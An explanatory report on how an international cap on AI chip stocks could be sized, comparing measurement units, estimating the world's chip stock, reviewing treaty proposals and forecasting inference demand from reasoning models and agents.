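# Sizing international AI chip stock caps against projected inference demand

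## What a chip stock cap is and what it must leave room for

An AI chip stock cap is an agreed limit on the amount of AI computing hardware that countries may hold. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built mainly to train and run AI models; Nvidia's data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best known. The stock is all the AI chips that exist at a given moment, not the number that manufacturers make or sell in a year.

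No international cap on AI chip stocks exists. The closest measure any government has taken, a US rule of January 2025 that capped chip exports to most countries, is no longer in effect. The idea of a stock cap comes from researchers who want governments to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. They focus on hardware because it is easier to find and count than software or ideas. But the same hardware also runs the AI services that people and businesses use every day, and few of these researchers want to shut those down. A cap therefore has to leave room for a large and growing amount of ordinary use.

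### Training and inference on the same chips

AI chips mostly multiply large tables of numbers. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic, and rate a chip by how many it can do per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, can do about 989 trillion per second at 16-bit precision. It has become the standard for comparing chips, so a chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents (H100e).

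An AI model consists of billions or trillions of numerical parameters. In training, chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the parameters. In inference, they apply the trained parameters to a user's text and produce an answer one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time. Both jobs rely on the same multiplications, so a chip that does one can usually do the other. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of the world's AI hardware, treats processing speed as most directly relevant to training but also a strong proxy for inference.

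Training and inference differ mainly in how much the chips have to communicate. A large training run spreads one computation over thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging updates to the parameters they share. Inference consists of many separate requests, so chips serving different users don't need to communicate with each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much more bandwidth between chips than inference does. Chips connected by slow enough cables can in effect do only inference. But an owner can make them usable for training again by replacing the cables, and counting the chips would not reveal the change.

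How much inference a given number of people will want depends heavily on what they ask for, so a cap sized for chatbot use could be far too small if the same people delegate their work to AI. The token counts that follow are made up but plausible. A chatbot that answers a question in 300 tokens makes about 300 passes through the model. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and if those steps run to 5,000 tokens, it generates nearly 18 times as much text to give the same 300-token reply. An agent works through a task over many steps, using tools as it goes. Forty steps of 1,000 tokens come to 40,000 tokens, more than 130 times the chatbot's output, and at each step the model also has to take account of a growing pile of instructions, files and earlier results. Operators avoid some of that computation by storing intermediate calculations, but every new token still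 draws on the stored context, so long tasks take more computation per token as well as more tokens.

### Stock, headroom, shortfall and slack

Suppose, for illustration, that a cap takes effect when the world holds 50 million H100e, and that the parties set it at 100 million. The roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would grow to about 50 million in one year at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year. Headroom is the cap divided by the stock on the day the cap takes effect. Here it is 2, so the stock may double.

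Whether the cap causes a shortfall or leaves slack depends on the required stock, the number of H100e needed to serve the forecast demand at a stated price and quality of service. If permitted uses come to need 130 million H100e, a cap of 100 million leaves a shortfall of 30 million, so some users go without and others pay more or accept slower or weaker models. If permitted uses need only 70 million, owners could use the spare 30 million for whatever the agreement restricts.

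A cap can be large enough for all permitted uses and still leave them short of chips, because it limits the total stock without determining who gets it. Suppose the cap is 100 million chips, permitted uses need 70 million, and developers want another 60 million for large training runs. The cap binds, meaning that it holds the stock below the 130 million buyers would otherwise install, but it still exceeds what permitted uses need by 30 million. If the developers outbid everyone else for the full 60 million, however, only 40 million remain for permitted uses. Preventing this takes use verification, which means checks on what chips are doing. Any calculation that subtracts required stock from the cap and calls the remainder slack assumes that such checks work at least well enough to give permitted uses first claim.

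### Published proposals

Writers on AI governance use the word "cap" for several different limits, most of which do not restrict the stock of chips. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses "global compute cap" to mean a ban on developing AI systems above a compute threshold. The "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would give each advanced chip a unique ID and restrict how members use the chips, forbidding excessively risky training runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to a stock cap. It proposes ceilings on chip output, which countries or blocs would divide among their manufacturers as quotas, but the stock can keep growing under such ceilings.

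Even caps on chip production are unusual. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two of them, while seven included a registry of where chips are. Where proposals give thresholds, these are the amounts of computing above which somebody could break the rules, not limits on how much the world may own.

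One of the two is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. Under the November 2025 draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward such systems, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing AI. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Models that predate the agreement could be trained further with at most 10^23 FLOP. The 10^24 limit was already below the state of the art when the draft was written, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

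The draft also forbids groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed that limit, but 16 chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed it by accident. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited training scale. Owners of large data centers keep their chips, which stay in place under inspection.

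The articles on training, chip consolidation, production and chip use do not limit how many chips a party may hold, as long as inspectors can monitor them. Article VI, on production, requires the coalition to track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and halts production at any plant the coalition cannot track. Chip sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial. Sales of chipmaking equipment are restricted more tightly, even between parties, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw.

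The draft comes closest to a stock cap in the seventh paragraph of that article, which allows the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to limit total annual production of AI chips but gives no number. The limits should allow "replacement of aging chips and modest expansion for approved applications" while preventing a stockpile that would help a party develop superintelligence faster after withdrawing.

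A numerical production limit implies a limit on the stock. If owners retire a fraction *d* of their chips each year and factories make *P* new ones, a stock of *S* becomes (1 − *d*)*S* + *P* a year later, and it settles at *P*/*d*, where retirements match production. If owners retired a fifth of their chips each year, for example, production of 10 million H100e a year would hold the stock at 50 million, and 15 million a year would let it climb toward 75 million. Retired chips leave the stock only when the coalition certifies their destruction, because Article V counts broken and surplus chips as working until then.

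Scher and colleagues rely mainly on controlling how chips are used. Article VII provides for on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared workloads to verify the declarations. The coalition may also restrict the bandwidth between chips. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the chips must be powered off. They also considered two harsher designs. One would decommission existing chips and the supply chain, after which a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. The other would ban all new production, which would lower the risk of diversion, though factories would still need some monitoring. Both would give up benefits that Scher and colleagues wanted to keep. A stock cap would be stricter than their own design but less strict than these two.

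They acknowledge that their scheme assumes training is the dangerous activity and running today's models is safe. Once a model exists that could do catastrophic harm just by running, or that could automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover inference too. The cap would then need to restrict some of the inference it would otherwise have to accommodate.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, is a closely related text that accompanies a 2025 book on the same danger. It has the same training thresholds and 16-chip rule, and it also presumes approval of chip sales between parties. But it has no clause on annual production, so the monitored stock could grow as fast as factories could supply it.

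*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, gives numbers for the stock. In its "Plan A", which the group recommends but does not predict, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, which quotes the terms, the participating countries let their combined output of robots and computing hardware grow no more than fourfold a year. The American ceiling for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents.

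Other accounts of the plan give different rates. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Tom Davidson, quotes a supplement in which the compute stock grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year (fivefold) from 2030 to 2033 and by 0.1 to 0.3 a year (1.3-fold to twofold) from 2034 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the project, report a cap of one doubling a year. That matches the top of the later range, so the figures probably describe different years rather than contradict each other. It is less clear how the fourfold limit on production relates to the fivefold growth in the stock.

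In the scenario, one country's cap is five billion H100e, about 250 times the total sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The cap still binds, because demand for robots and compute is so high that permits become scarce and expensive. A cap's size relative to today's stock is therefore a poor guide to whether it will bind. That depends on how much demand has changed by the time the cap applies.

Davidson instead objects that a stock this large would make any breakdown of the deal more dangerous, because whoever defected would have far more computing power to race with. He leans toward starting with a ban on new compute and new chip factories, which is a headroom of 1 in the terms used here, and letting AI improve slowly through better software. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one contributor to the scenario also supported a variant that heavily restricts compute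 supply. The contributor guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own, but didn't say how many chips it would allow.

Plan A has a separate trigger for consumer hardware, which falls outside most definitions of an AI chip. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, if production of consumer chips seemed on course to reach about twice its current level, governments might need to introduce tradable permits, have the chips redesigned so they cannot train AI, or both.

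*AI 2040* appears to be the only one of these proposals that gives figures for the stock itself. It allows three years of fivefold growth, a headroom of about 125, while Davidson's alternative has a headroom of 1, though both come from people who want to prevent the same catastrophe.

A cap that is too low leaves permitted users without enough chips, and the loss grows as people hand more tasks to reasoning models and agents. But the cap restrains little if it is too high, because others can train models on the chips that permitted users do not need.

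## Choosing the unit and counting the existing chips

Whatever unit the parties choose for a cap, owners will look for hardware that does more work per unit counted. If a cap limited the number of chips, for example, owners could scrap small chips and buy the largest on the market. Other candidate units are peak FLOP/s, a US export-control score called total processing performance, memory bandwidth, measured inference throughput, and electric power.

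The same chip can count for very different amounts under these units. The figures below follow from Nvidia's specifications, with the H100 set at 1.

| Nvidia chip | Number of chips | Peak FLOP/s | Total processing performance | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| H20 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| H200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |
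| GB300 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2 |

### What each unit measures

A simple chip count is the easiest to check, since inspectors can compare serial numbers with the factory's records. But chips differ so much in speed that a count is a poor measure of computing power. In sales data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Google's older TPU v4i works out at 0.07 H100e, about 1/36 the speed of a GB300. The speed of the average chip can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but their combined computing power doubled.

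Peak FLOP/s, the basis of the H100-equivalent (H100e), corrects for this. An inspector identifies the chip model, looks up its rating, and can confirm the rating with a short test on a sample. The parties still have to agree on a numerical precision, because most chips run faster on shorter numbers. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, while Google's TPU v4 runs at the same speed on both, so a TPU v4 counts as 0.28 H100e at 16 bits and 0.14 at 8 bits. Epoch's conversions match the 8-bit ratings, and the running example uses those conversions.

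Total processing performance (TPP) avoids picking one precision. The US government uses it to decide which chips need an export license. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and takes the highest result:

TPP = the largest value of (peak speed at *b* bits × *b*)

The H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. The GB300 has a TPP of 40,000 at 8 bits but about 60,000 in its fast 4-bit mode, so it counts as 3.8 H100s instead of 2.5. TPP is a practical unit because chipmakers and export officials already calculate it.

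Neither peak FLOP/s nor TPP accounts for memory. Nvidia built the H20 for the Chinese market to stay under the US limits. It has 15% of the H100's peak speed but about 20% more memory bandwidth, which makes it a much better inference chip than its peak speed or TPP would indicate. In April 2025 the US government required export licenses for the H20 and for chips that match its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

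Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. It often limits inference, because the chip must reread the model's parameters and the user's stored context for each new token. Inspectors could check it the same way as peak speed. But a cap on bandwidth alone would let peak speed rise freely, and large training runs depend heavily on peak speed. It would also give too much weight to a few inference chips that keep model parameters in a small, very fast memory on the chip itself. One of these chips can have many times the bandwidth of an H100 while holding only a small fraction of a large model.

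Measured throughput comes closest to what users care about. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 turns long. The test finds how many agents a system can serve at once while most of their requests run at a set speed of 20, 60 or 180 tokens a second. The choice of speed greatly affects the result. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. It produced about 48,900 tokens a second with 1,536 simultaneous requests, while the same class of system produced about 800 with five. A treaty would have to specify the operating conditions under which throughput is measured.

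It would also have to cope with owners who want a low score. Vendors tune their systems for benchmarks because high scores help sell chips, but under a cap a high score would use up more of the owner's allowance. An owner could therefore submit a badly tuned system and tune it properly afterwards. Tuning can make a large difference. Artificial Analysis saw the serving setups for one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, improve almost daily after its release. Nexithon Technologies describes another test, in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius got 3.7 times as many tokens from the same eight chips by adding a shared store for earlier context. WEKA sells such storage and had an interest in reporting a large gain, but even half that gain would be enough to undermine a cap.

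Electric power is the easiest unit to check from a distance, since a large data center needs substations, cooling equipment and a supply contract. The parties would have to agree on where to measure it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts per H100e. An earlier Epoch estimate, reported in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, put the world's chips at over 15 million H100e and over 10 gigawatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. The lower figure probably counts power for the chips but not for the buildings that house them.

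A power cap would also fail to limit much of the growth in computing capacity. By Epoch's conversion, OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years to the end of 2025, while their computing capacity grew from 100,000 to 1.7 million H100e, so peak speed per gigawatt rose by a factor of about 1.8. Agent work per watt rises much faster. NVIDIA says the GB300 delivers up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of the H200 on one model, and Vera Rubin up to 30 times that of the GB300 at one demanding speed. These are a vendor's best cases, but a fraction of these gains would be enough to make a power cap a weak limit on inference within a few years. A cap on power use would also miss chips stored in warehouses, since they draw no power.

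### Why work per H100-equivalent is rising

The H100-equivalent, which compares chips by peak speed, also mismeasures inference capacity, and Epoch has estimated by how much. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which models how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of tasks, taking account of memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed. Nexithon Technologies reports that, by this index, a GB300 can do about 25 times as much agent work as an H100, with only 2.5 times the peak speed. One H100-equivalent of GB300s therefore does about ten times the agent work of an actual H100.

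Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with Epoch's sales data. It finds that in the year to mid-2026, the world's computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 and its capacity to run agents grew by a factor of 4.6. The average H100-equivalent could therefore do about 1.8 times (4.6 / 2.6) as much agent work as a year earlier. A cap set in H100-equivalents would not have accounted for that gain.

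Newer chips gain most on long-context work, mainly because of memory. A group of linked chips has to hold one copy of the model plus the stored context of every agent it is serving. Suppose the model takes up 500 gigabytes and each agent's context takes up 5. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes in total, which leaves room for 28 agents, or 3.5 per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has about 20,700 gigabytes, enough for about 4,000 agents, or 56 per chip. Each GB300 has only 3.6 times the memory of an H100 but serves 16 times as many agents, because the model no longer fills most of the space. Each agent would run about a third slower on the newer rack, because a GB300 takes longer to read through its larger memory, so the gain in tokens per chip would be about 11 times. The gain would be smaller for short chats, which need little stored context.

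The links between chips also affect capacity. Nvidia sells nearly the same silicon in racks of 72 linked chips and in servers of eight, and the index assigns each chip in the rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a chip in the server. A rating of the individual chip would miss that difference. SemiAnalysis runs a similar test with recorded coding sessions and finds that storage for earlier context and data transfer between machines affect the results, as does raw chip speed.

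Under a frozen stock, this kind of gain would come only as owners replaced old chips. It came quickly in 2026 because the stock was growing fast. If capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, more than 60% of it is less than a year old. Suppose instead that a frozen stock of 50 million H100e is half H100s and half GB300s, and that owners replace a fifth of the total each year with GB300s, starting with the oldest chips. Capacity for agent work would rise by about a third in the first year and a quarter in the second. Once the H100s were gone, it would level off at 1.8 times its starting level, unless a better chip had come out by then.

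However, a cap would probably speed up replacement, because owners might not wait for chips to wear out. Once the allowance is scarce, an owner running agents could scrap five working H100s, install two GB300s in their place, and get ten times the agent work for the same number of H100-equivalents. The parties could slow replacement with a limit on annual production like the one in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

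They could also write the cap in units of the index, but that would create a worse loophole. Twenty-five H100s would count the same as one GB300, even though the H100s together have ten times its peak speed. A developer who wanted to train a forbidden model could fill its allowance with old chips and hold far more training capacity than the cap was meant to allow. The old chips would need more power and cabling, but a determined developer might accept that.

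Peak speed tracks training capacity more closely than inference capacity. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's newest system delivers up to twice the performance in training and more than ten times the throughput per watt in agent work. If an agreement restricts training and permits inference, the capacity that a cap in H100-equivalents fails to count is therefore mostly for the permitted use, which is better than failing to count training capacity. But better inference also helps with training reasoning models, since much of that training consists of having the model write out answers and then grading them. And if the agreement later restricted some inference, some of the uncounted capacity would be for restricted uses as well.

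On balance, the H100-equivalent at a fixed precision seems the best legal unit. Owners could also declare the memory, bandwidth and size of each linked group, so the parties could at least see how much more work the capped stock was doing.

### How many chips there are

There is no official register of AI chips, and companies seldom publish exact sales, so Epoch AI bases its estimates on earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and press coverage. Its *Methodology* describes the calculation for Nvidia and AMD, which divides revenue among chip models and then uses an assumed price to convert it into a number of chips. Epoch estimates that about 791,000 H100s and H200s were sold in the third quarter of 2024, which at $25,000 each comes to $19.8 billion. At an average price of $20,000, the same revenue would mean 989,000 chips.

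The chip count is sensitive to these prices, as a bug in the model showed. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the bug had set Nvidia's prices for 2024 and 2025 too high, which made the chip count too low. When Epoch fixed it, the count of H100s and H200s came out higher than Nvidia's own disclosure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions slightly and ended up almost where it had started. Nvidia's disclosure can therefore be used to check the model's count of its chips, but other companies have disclosed less.

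The error ranges reflect this. Epoch's 90% interval runs from 676,000 to 930,000 for those 791,000 Nvidia chips, and from about 16,000 to 72,000 for Google's TPU v6e in the same quarter. Epoch calls its ranges for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" because it has no revenue model for the company. It gives no range for some of Amazon's chips. The data also leave out companies with smaller chip programs, so the total is probably a little low.

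Epoch AI's chip estimates can be partly checked against the supply chain. Every chip uses a known amount of silicon wafer, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component data compares what the estimated chips would have needed with what suppliers could provide. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that its annual component figures agree with those of several outside analysts. This cross-check would catch a large error but is less useful for catching a small one, because the component model takes its chip numbers from the same sales estimates.

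Estimates for a single quarter of Nvidia's best-documented chips are uncertain by about 15%. The same error in a total stock of 50 million H100e would be 7.5 million H100e, more than four times the roughly 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Inspectors could use sales estimates to check whether the treaty parties' declarations are roughly plausible, but they would need serial numbers and factory records to find a hidden cluster.

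Epoch AI estimates that total sales reached about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because sellers may book revenue before a cloud company takes delivery, and the buyer then has to install the chips. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, though it had cut this to weeks by late that year. About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, or about 12 million if they take two.

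The total for the end of 2025 appears to be the latest available, so a figure for the end of 2026 has to be estimated from sales growth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about six times in 2023. The total stock can grow faster or slower than these additions. It tripled in 2025, so buyers added about 13 million of the 20 million H100e that year. If they added 2.5 times as much in 2026, or 33 million, the total would reach about 53 million. If sales instead grew 26% each quarter from roughly 4 million in the last quarter of 2025, the total would reach 49 million. In an article of May 2026, Epoch expected the stock to roughly triple again, which would make it 60 million.

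These totals include chips that owners have since scrapped, but the effect is still small. Epoch's data list only about 1.6 million H100e for 2022 and 2023 together. If owners had scrapped all of those chips, a total of 50 million would fall by about 3%.

New chip models are a bigger problem for a baseline that relies on company accounts. Nvidia had begun to ship its Rubin chips by the autumn of 2026, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. A count based on those accounts would have left out the newest chips on the market.

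### Which chips count

The gap between 12 and 20 million shows how much the total depends on when a chip enters the count. If the cap covered only installed chips, a party could store any number of chips without breaking it, then install them all on the day it withdrew. At the growth rates above, one quarter's production at the end of 2026 is about 10 million H100e, a fifth of the whole stock. It is safer to count a chip once it leaves the packaging plant with a serial number, and to count stored and undelivered chips in full.

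Under that rule, some of the cap goes to chips that are not yet running. If 50 million H100e exist at the end of 2026, about 40 million would be running with a lag of one quarter between production and use, and about 30 million with a lag of two. Any comparison of the cap with the required stock has to allow for this gap. The gap would shrink if growth slowed. If factories made only 10 million H100e a year to replace old chips, a lag of one quarter would leave 2.5 million waiting.

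A cap needs a rule for failed chips because an owner can report a working chip as broken, order a replacement and keep both. The certified-destruction rule in the draft by Scher and colleagues would close this gap. It also suits retired chips, which might otherwise be sold to a buyer outside the agreement. The rule would cost owners some money, since they could no longer sell old hardware abroad or keep dead chips for parts without using up their allowance.

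Replacement should be measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). If owners could swap chips one for one, they could replace each A100 with a GB300, which has eight times the peak speed. If replacement were measured in H100e, they would have to destroy eight A100s first. Data centers also need some overlap, because few operators can switch off old machines before the new ones work. If owners replaced a fifth of a 50 million H100e stock each year and kept old and new chips side by side for three months, the overlap would be about 2.5 million H100e at any time. The parties could allow this overlap above the cap, with a deadline for destroying each old chip, or require owners to fit it under the cap.

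The running example starts from 50 million H100e at the end of 2026, measured by peak 8-bit speed. This total includes every AI chip that has left the factory, except those certifiably destroyed, so chips that are in boxes, in transit or broken still count. About 40 million H100e are in operation.

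## Forecasting inference demand from reasoning models and agents

Whether 50 million or 100 million H100e would be enough depends on how much inference people will want while the cap is in force. Forecasters usually count inference in tokens, including both the tokens a model writes and those it reads. The daily total depends on four factors:

tokens per day = users × tasks per user × (tokens written per task + context read per task)

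Context is whatever a model must take into account as it writes. A chatbot processes it once for each question, while an agent processes it again at every step.

### How reasoning and agents raise the total

Suppose that, of the three systems described earlier, the chatbot and the reasoning model each read 500 tokens of question and instructions. The 40-step agent starts by reading 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 1,000 tokens that the agent writes and 1,000 tokens of results from its tools.

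| Task | Tokens written | Context read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answer | 300 | 500 | 800 |
| Reasoning answer | 5,300 | 500 | 5,800 |
| Agent, 40 steps | 40,000 | 1,960,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Agent, 80 steps | 80,000 | 7,120,000 | 7,200,000 |

Reasoning multiplies the total number of tokens by about seven, and all of the increase is in tokens written. The 40-step agent's total is 2,500 times the chatbot's, and 98% of it is context, most of which the agent has already read. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the context by 3.6, because later steps include a longer history. Real agents often shorten their history as they go, which slows this growth.

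Measured figures are similar. *The Shape of The AI Economy*, The Business Engineer's summary of a mid-2026 report by the research group Exponential View, gives about 3,390 tokens for a conversation about code and 4.17 million for an agent's coding task, roughly 1,200 times as many. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), a study of token use in coding agents, found that input tokens account for most of the cost even when the provider stores earlier context.

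Other published multipliers are far lower. Goldman Sachs' *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026) estimates that an agent uses 10 to 50 times as many tokens as a simple chatbot request. Gartner, a consultancy, puts the increase in inference cost at five times, according to TechRadar's *'There is no reliable, economical one-size-fits-all model on the horizon'*. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task and measure. Goldman modeled jobs like booking travel and answering customer calls, which are much shorter than writing software. Gartner compared costs, which rise less than token counts when most of the extra tokens are stored context. Kostov's *The State of the AI Economy* turns Exponential View's 1,200 into a ratio of computing power, but the actual ratio is probably much smaller for the same reason.

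Agents also raise the number of tasks per user. A person has to type each question to a chatbot, while an agent can work on a schedule, and one person can run several at once. There is some evidence that people are asking for more even in an ordinary consumer app. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that monthly users of the Gemini app rose from 400 million to over 900 million in the year to May 2026, while daily requests rose more than sevenfold. Requests per user therefore roughly tripled. The number of users is becoming the least important factor, because it can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Gemini passed a billion users in the third quarter of 2026, up 54% in a year.

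Suppose a billion people each ask five questions a day. They would use 4 trillion tokens a day with a chatbot, or 29 trillion with a reasoning model. If 3% of them also gave an agent ten 40-step tasks a day, those 30 million people would use another 600 trillion tokens a day, about 20 times the total for everyone's questions to the reasoning model. A forecast can therefore be right about how many people use AI and still be wrong about token use by a factor of ten.

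### Token counts through late 2026

The measured growth rate of Google's token volume depends heavily on the dates chosen. Google's services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, about 480 trillion in May 2025 and over 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, according to Pichai. Volume therefore grew 49-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. Google (2025) also reported 980 trillion in July 2025 and over 1.3 quadrillion that October. Volume thus doubled in the two months after May 2025, then grew 3.3-fold over the next ten months, a rate of about fourfold a year.

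The May total appears to be the latest for all of Google's services, but there are newer figures for its APIs, which other companies' software uses to send requests to Google's models. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) lists them by quarter. The APIs processed 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025, 10, 16 and 22 billion in the next three quarters, and nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.6 times as many in a year, with growth of roughly 40% to 60% each quarter. In May the APIs handled about 19 billion tokens a minute, roughly a quarter of Google's total. If the rest of Google's token use grew at the same rate after that, Google was processing about 5.4 quadrillion tokens a month by late October.

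World estimates are higher and have grown faster. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) cited an Exponential View estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter across all providers, or about 13 quadrillion a month, growing roughly tenfold a year. Exponential View's mid-2026 report puts the total above 30 quadrillion a month, up 14-fold in a year. The second figure is more than double the first, but the gap may reflect growth rather than a change of method, since the first estimate may describe an earlier quarter and use growing 14-fold a year more than doubles in four months. If the total was 30 quadrillion a month in mid-2026, it would reach about 60 quadrillion by the end of the year if it grew fourfold a year, and about 95 quadrillion if it grew tenfold.

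China's official count of daily token use rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to over 30 trillion by the end of June 2025, according to the head of its National Data Administration (TechNode, 2025). The Fujian provincial government's site (2026) gives later figures of 100 trillion for the end of 2025 and 140 trillion for March 2026. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) reports more than 500 trillion for June 2026, 17 times the level a year earlier. In EconoTimes' *Tencent Executive Links China’s 500 Trillion Daily Token Calls to AI Growth* (2026), a Tencent executive gives the same figure for July.

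Use would have had to grow 3.6-fold between March and June, after growing only 1.4-fold in the previous three months. Agents were spreading quickly that spring, so some of this growth is probably real, but some may come from a broader count. According to CGTN (2026), ByteDance's assistant Doubao alone was using over 120 trillion tokens a day in March. That would leave only about 20 trillion of the national total for Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek and everyone else, so the March total was probably too low. In August, the state news agency Xinhua still gave the current level as "140 trillion or more" in *1일 평균 사용량 140조 개 이상...中 토큰 경제, 新 성장 동력으로 부상* (2026).

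The official total for 2025 doesn't fit the daily figures well either. CnTechPost's *China's 2025 AI token usage hits 21.1 quadrillion amid exponential growth* (2026) takes that total, 21.1 quadrillion tokens, from a government survey. If daily use had risen steadily from 1 trillion tokens in January to 30 trillion in June, and then steadily to 100 trillion in December, the year's total would have been about 15 quadrillion. Either use jumped soon after June or the survey counted more than the daily series did.

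| Token count | Period | Growth over the period | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all services | May 2025 to May 2026 | 6.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Google, all services | July 2025 to May 2026 | 3.3 times | 4.1 times |
| Google, APIs | Q3 2025 to Q3 2026 | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| World, Exponential View | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 14 times | 14 times |
| China | June 2025 to June 2026 | 17 times | 17 times |
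| China | December 2025 to March 2026 | 1.4 times | 3.8 times |

At 500 trillion a day, China would account for about half of Exponential View's world total. If Exponential View relied on the Chinese counts, the two figures are not independent evidence of fast growth.

### An estimate from software engineers

To gauge demand, Epoch AI also asked how many tokens the world would use if all software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at two large technology companies.

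Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. Epoch assumed 25,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, which gives about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. For Apple, it used reports that some engineers may spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would buy about 5 million output tokens at the prices of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or 25 million at those of Kimi K2.6, a cheaper Chinese model. There are about 30 million software engineers in the world, and 47% of developers in a mid-2025 survey used AI every day, which implies about 14 million daily users.

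| Level of use | Output tokens per engineer per day | Output tokens per second, 14 million engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average | 1 million | 160 million |
| Apple's limit, at Claude Opus 4.7 prices | 5 million | 820 million |
| Apple's limit, at Kimi K2.6 prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion |

Epoch rounds this to a range of 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The top is about 25 times the bottom. A factor of five comes from the difference between Meta's average and Apple's limit, and another five comes from the price of the model alone. Uncertainty about the number of engineers, which Epoch puts at 20 to 50 million, matters much less.

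The top of the range looks too high as a forecast of what people would pay for. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day, the total would be about $1.5 trillion a year, nearly nine times the $175 billion in annualized revenue that Exponential View finds for all generative AI. The $300 is also an unusually high spending limit. Uber lets its engineers spend up to $1,500 a month, about $50 a day, and according to The Business Engineer even that is in the top 10% of AI spending per employee among 70,000 US businesses.

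The bottom of the range is easier to believe, because Meta's employees actually used those tokens. Meta's 60 trillion tokens a month is about 2 trillion a day, and Google's internal developer tools were processing over 3 trillion a day by May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. But the Meta figure is sensitive to the assumed context. If the models processed 128,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, as they might in long coding sessions, the 60 trillion would contain only a fifth as many output tokens.

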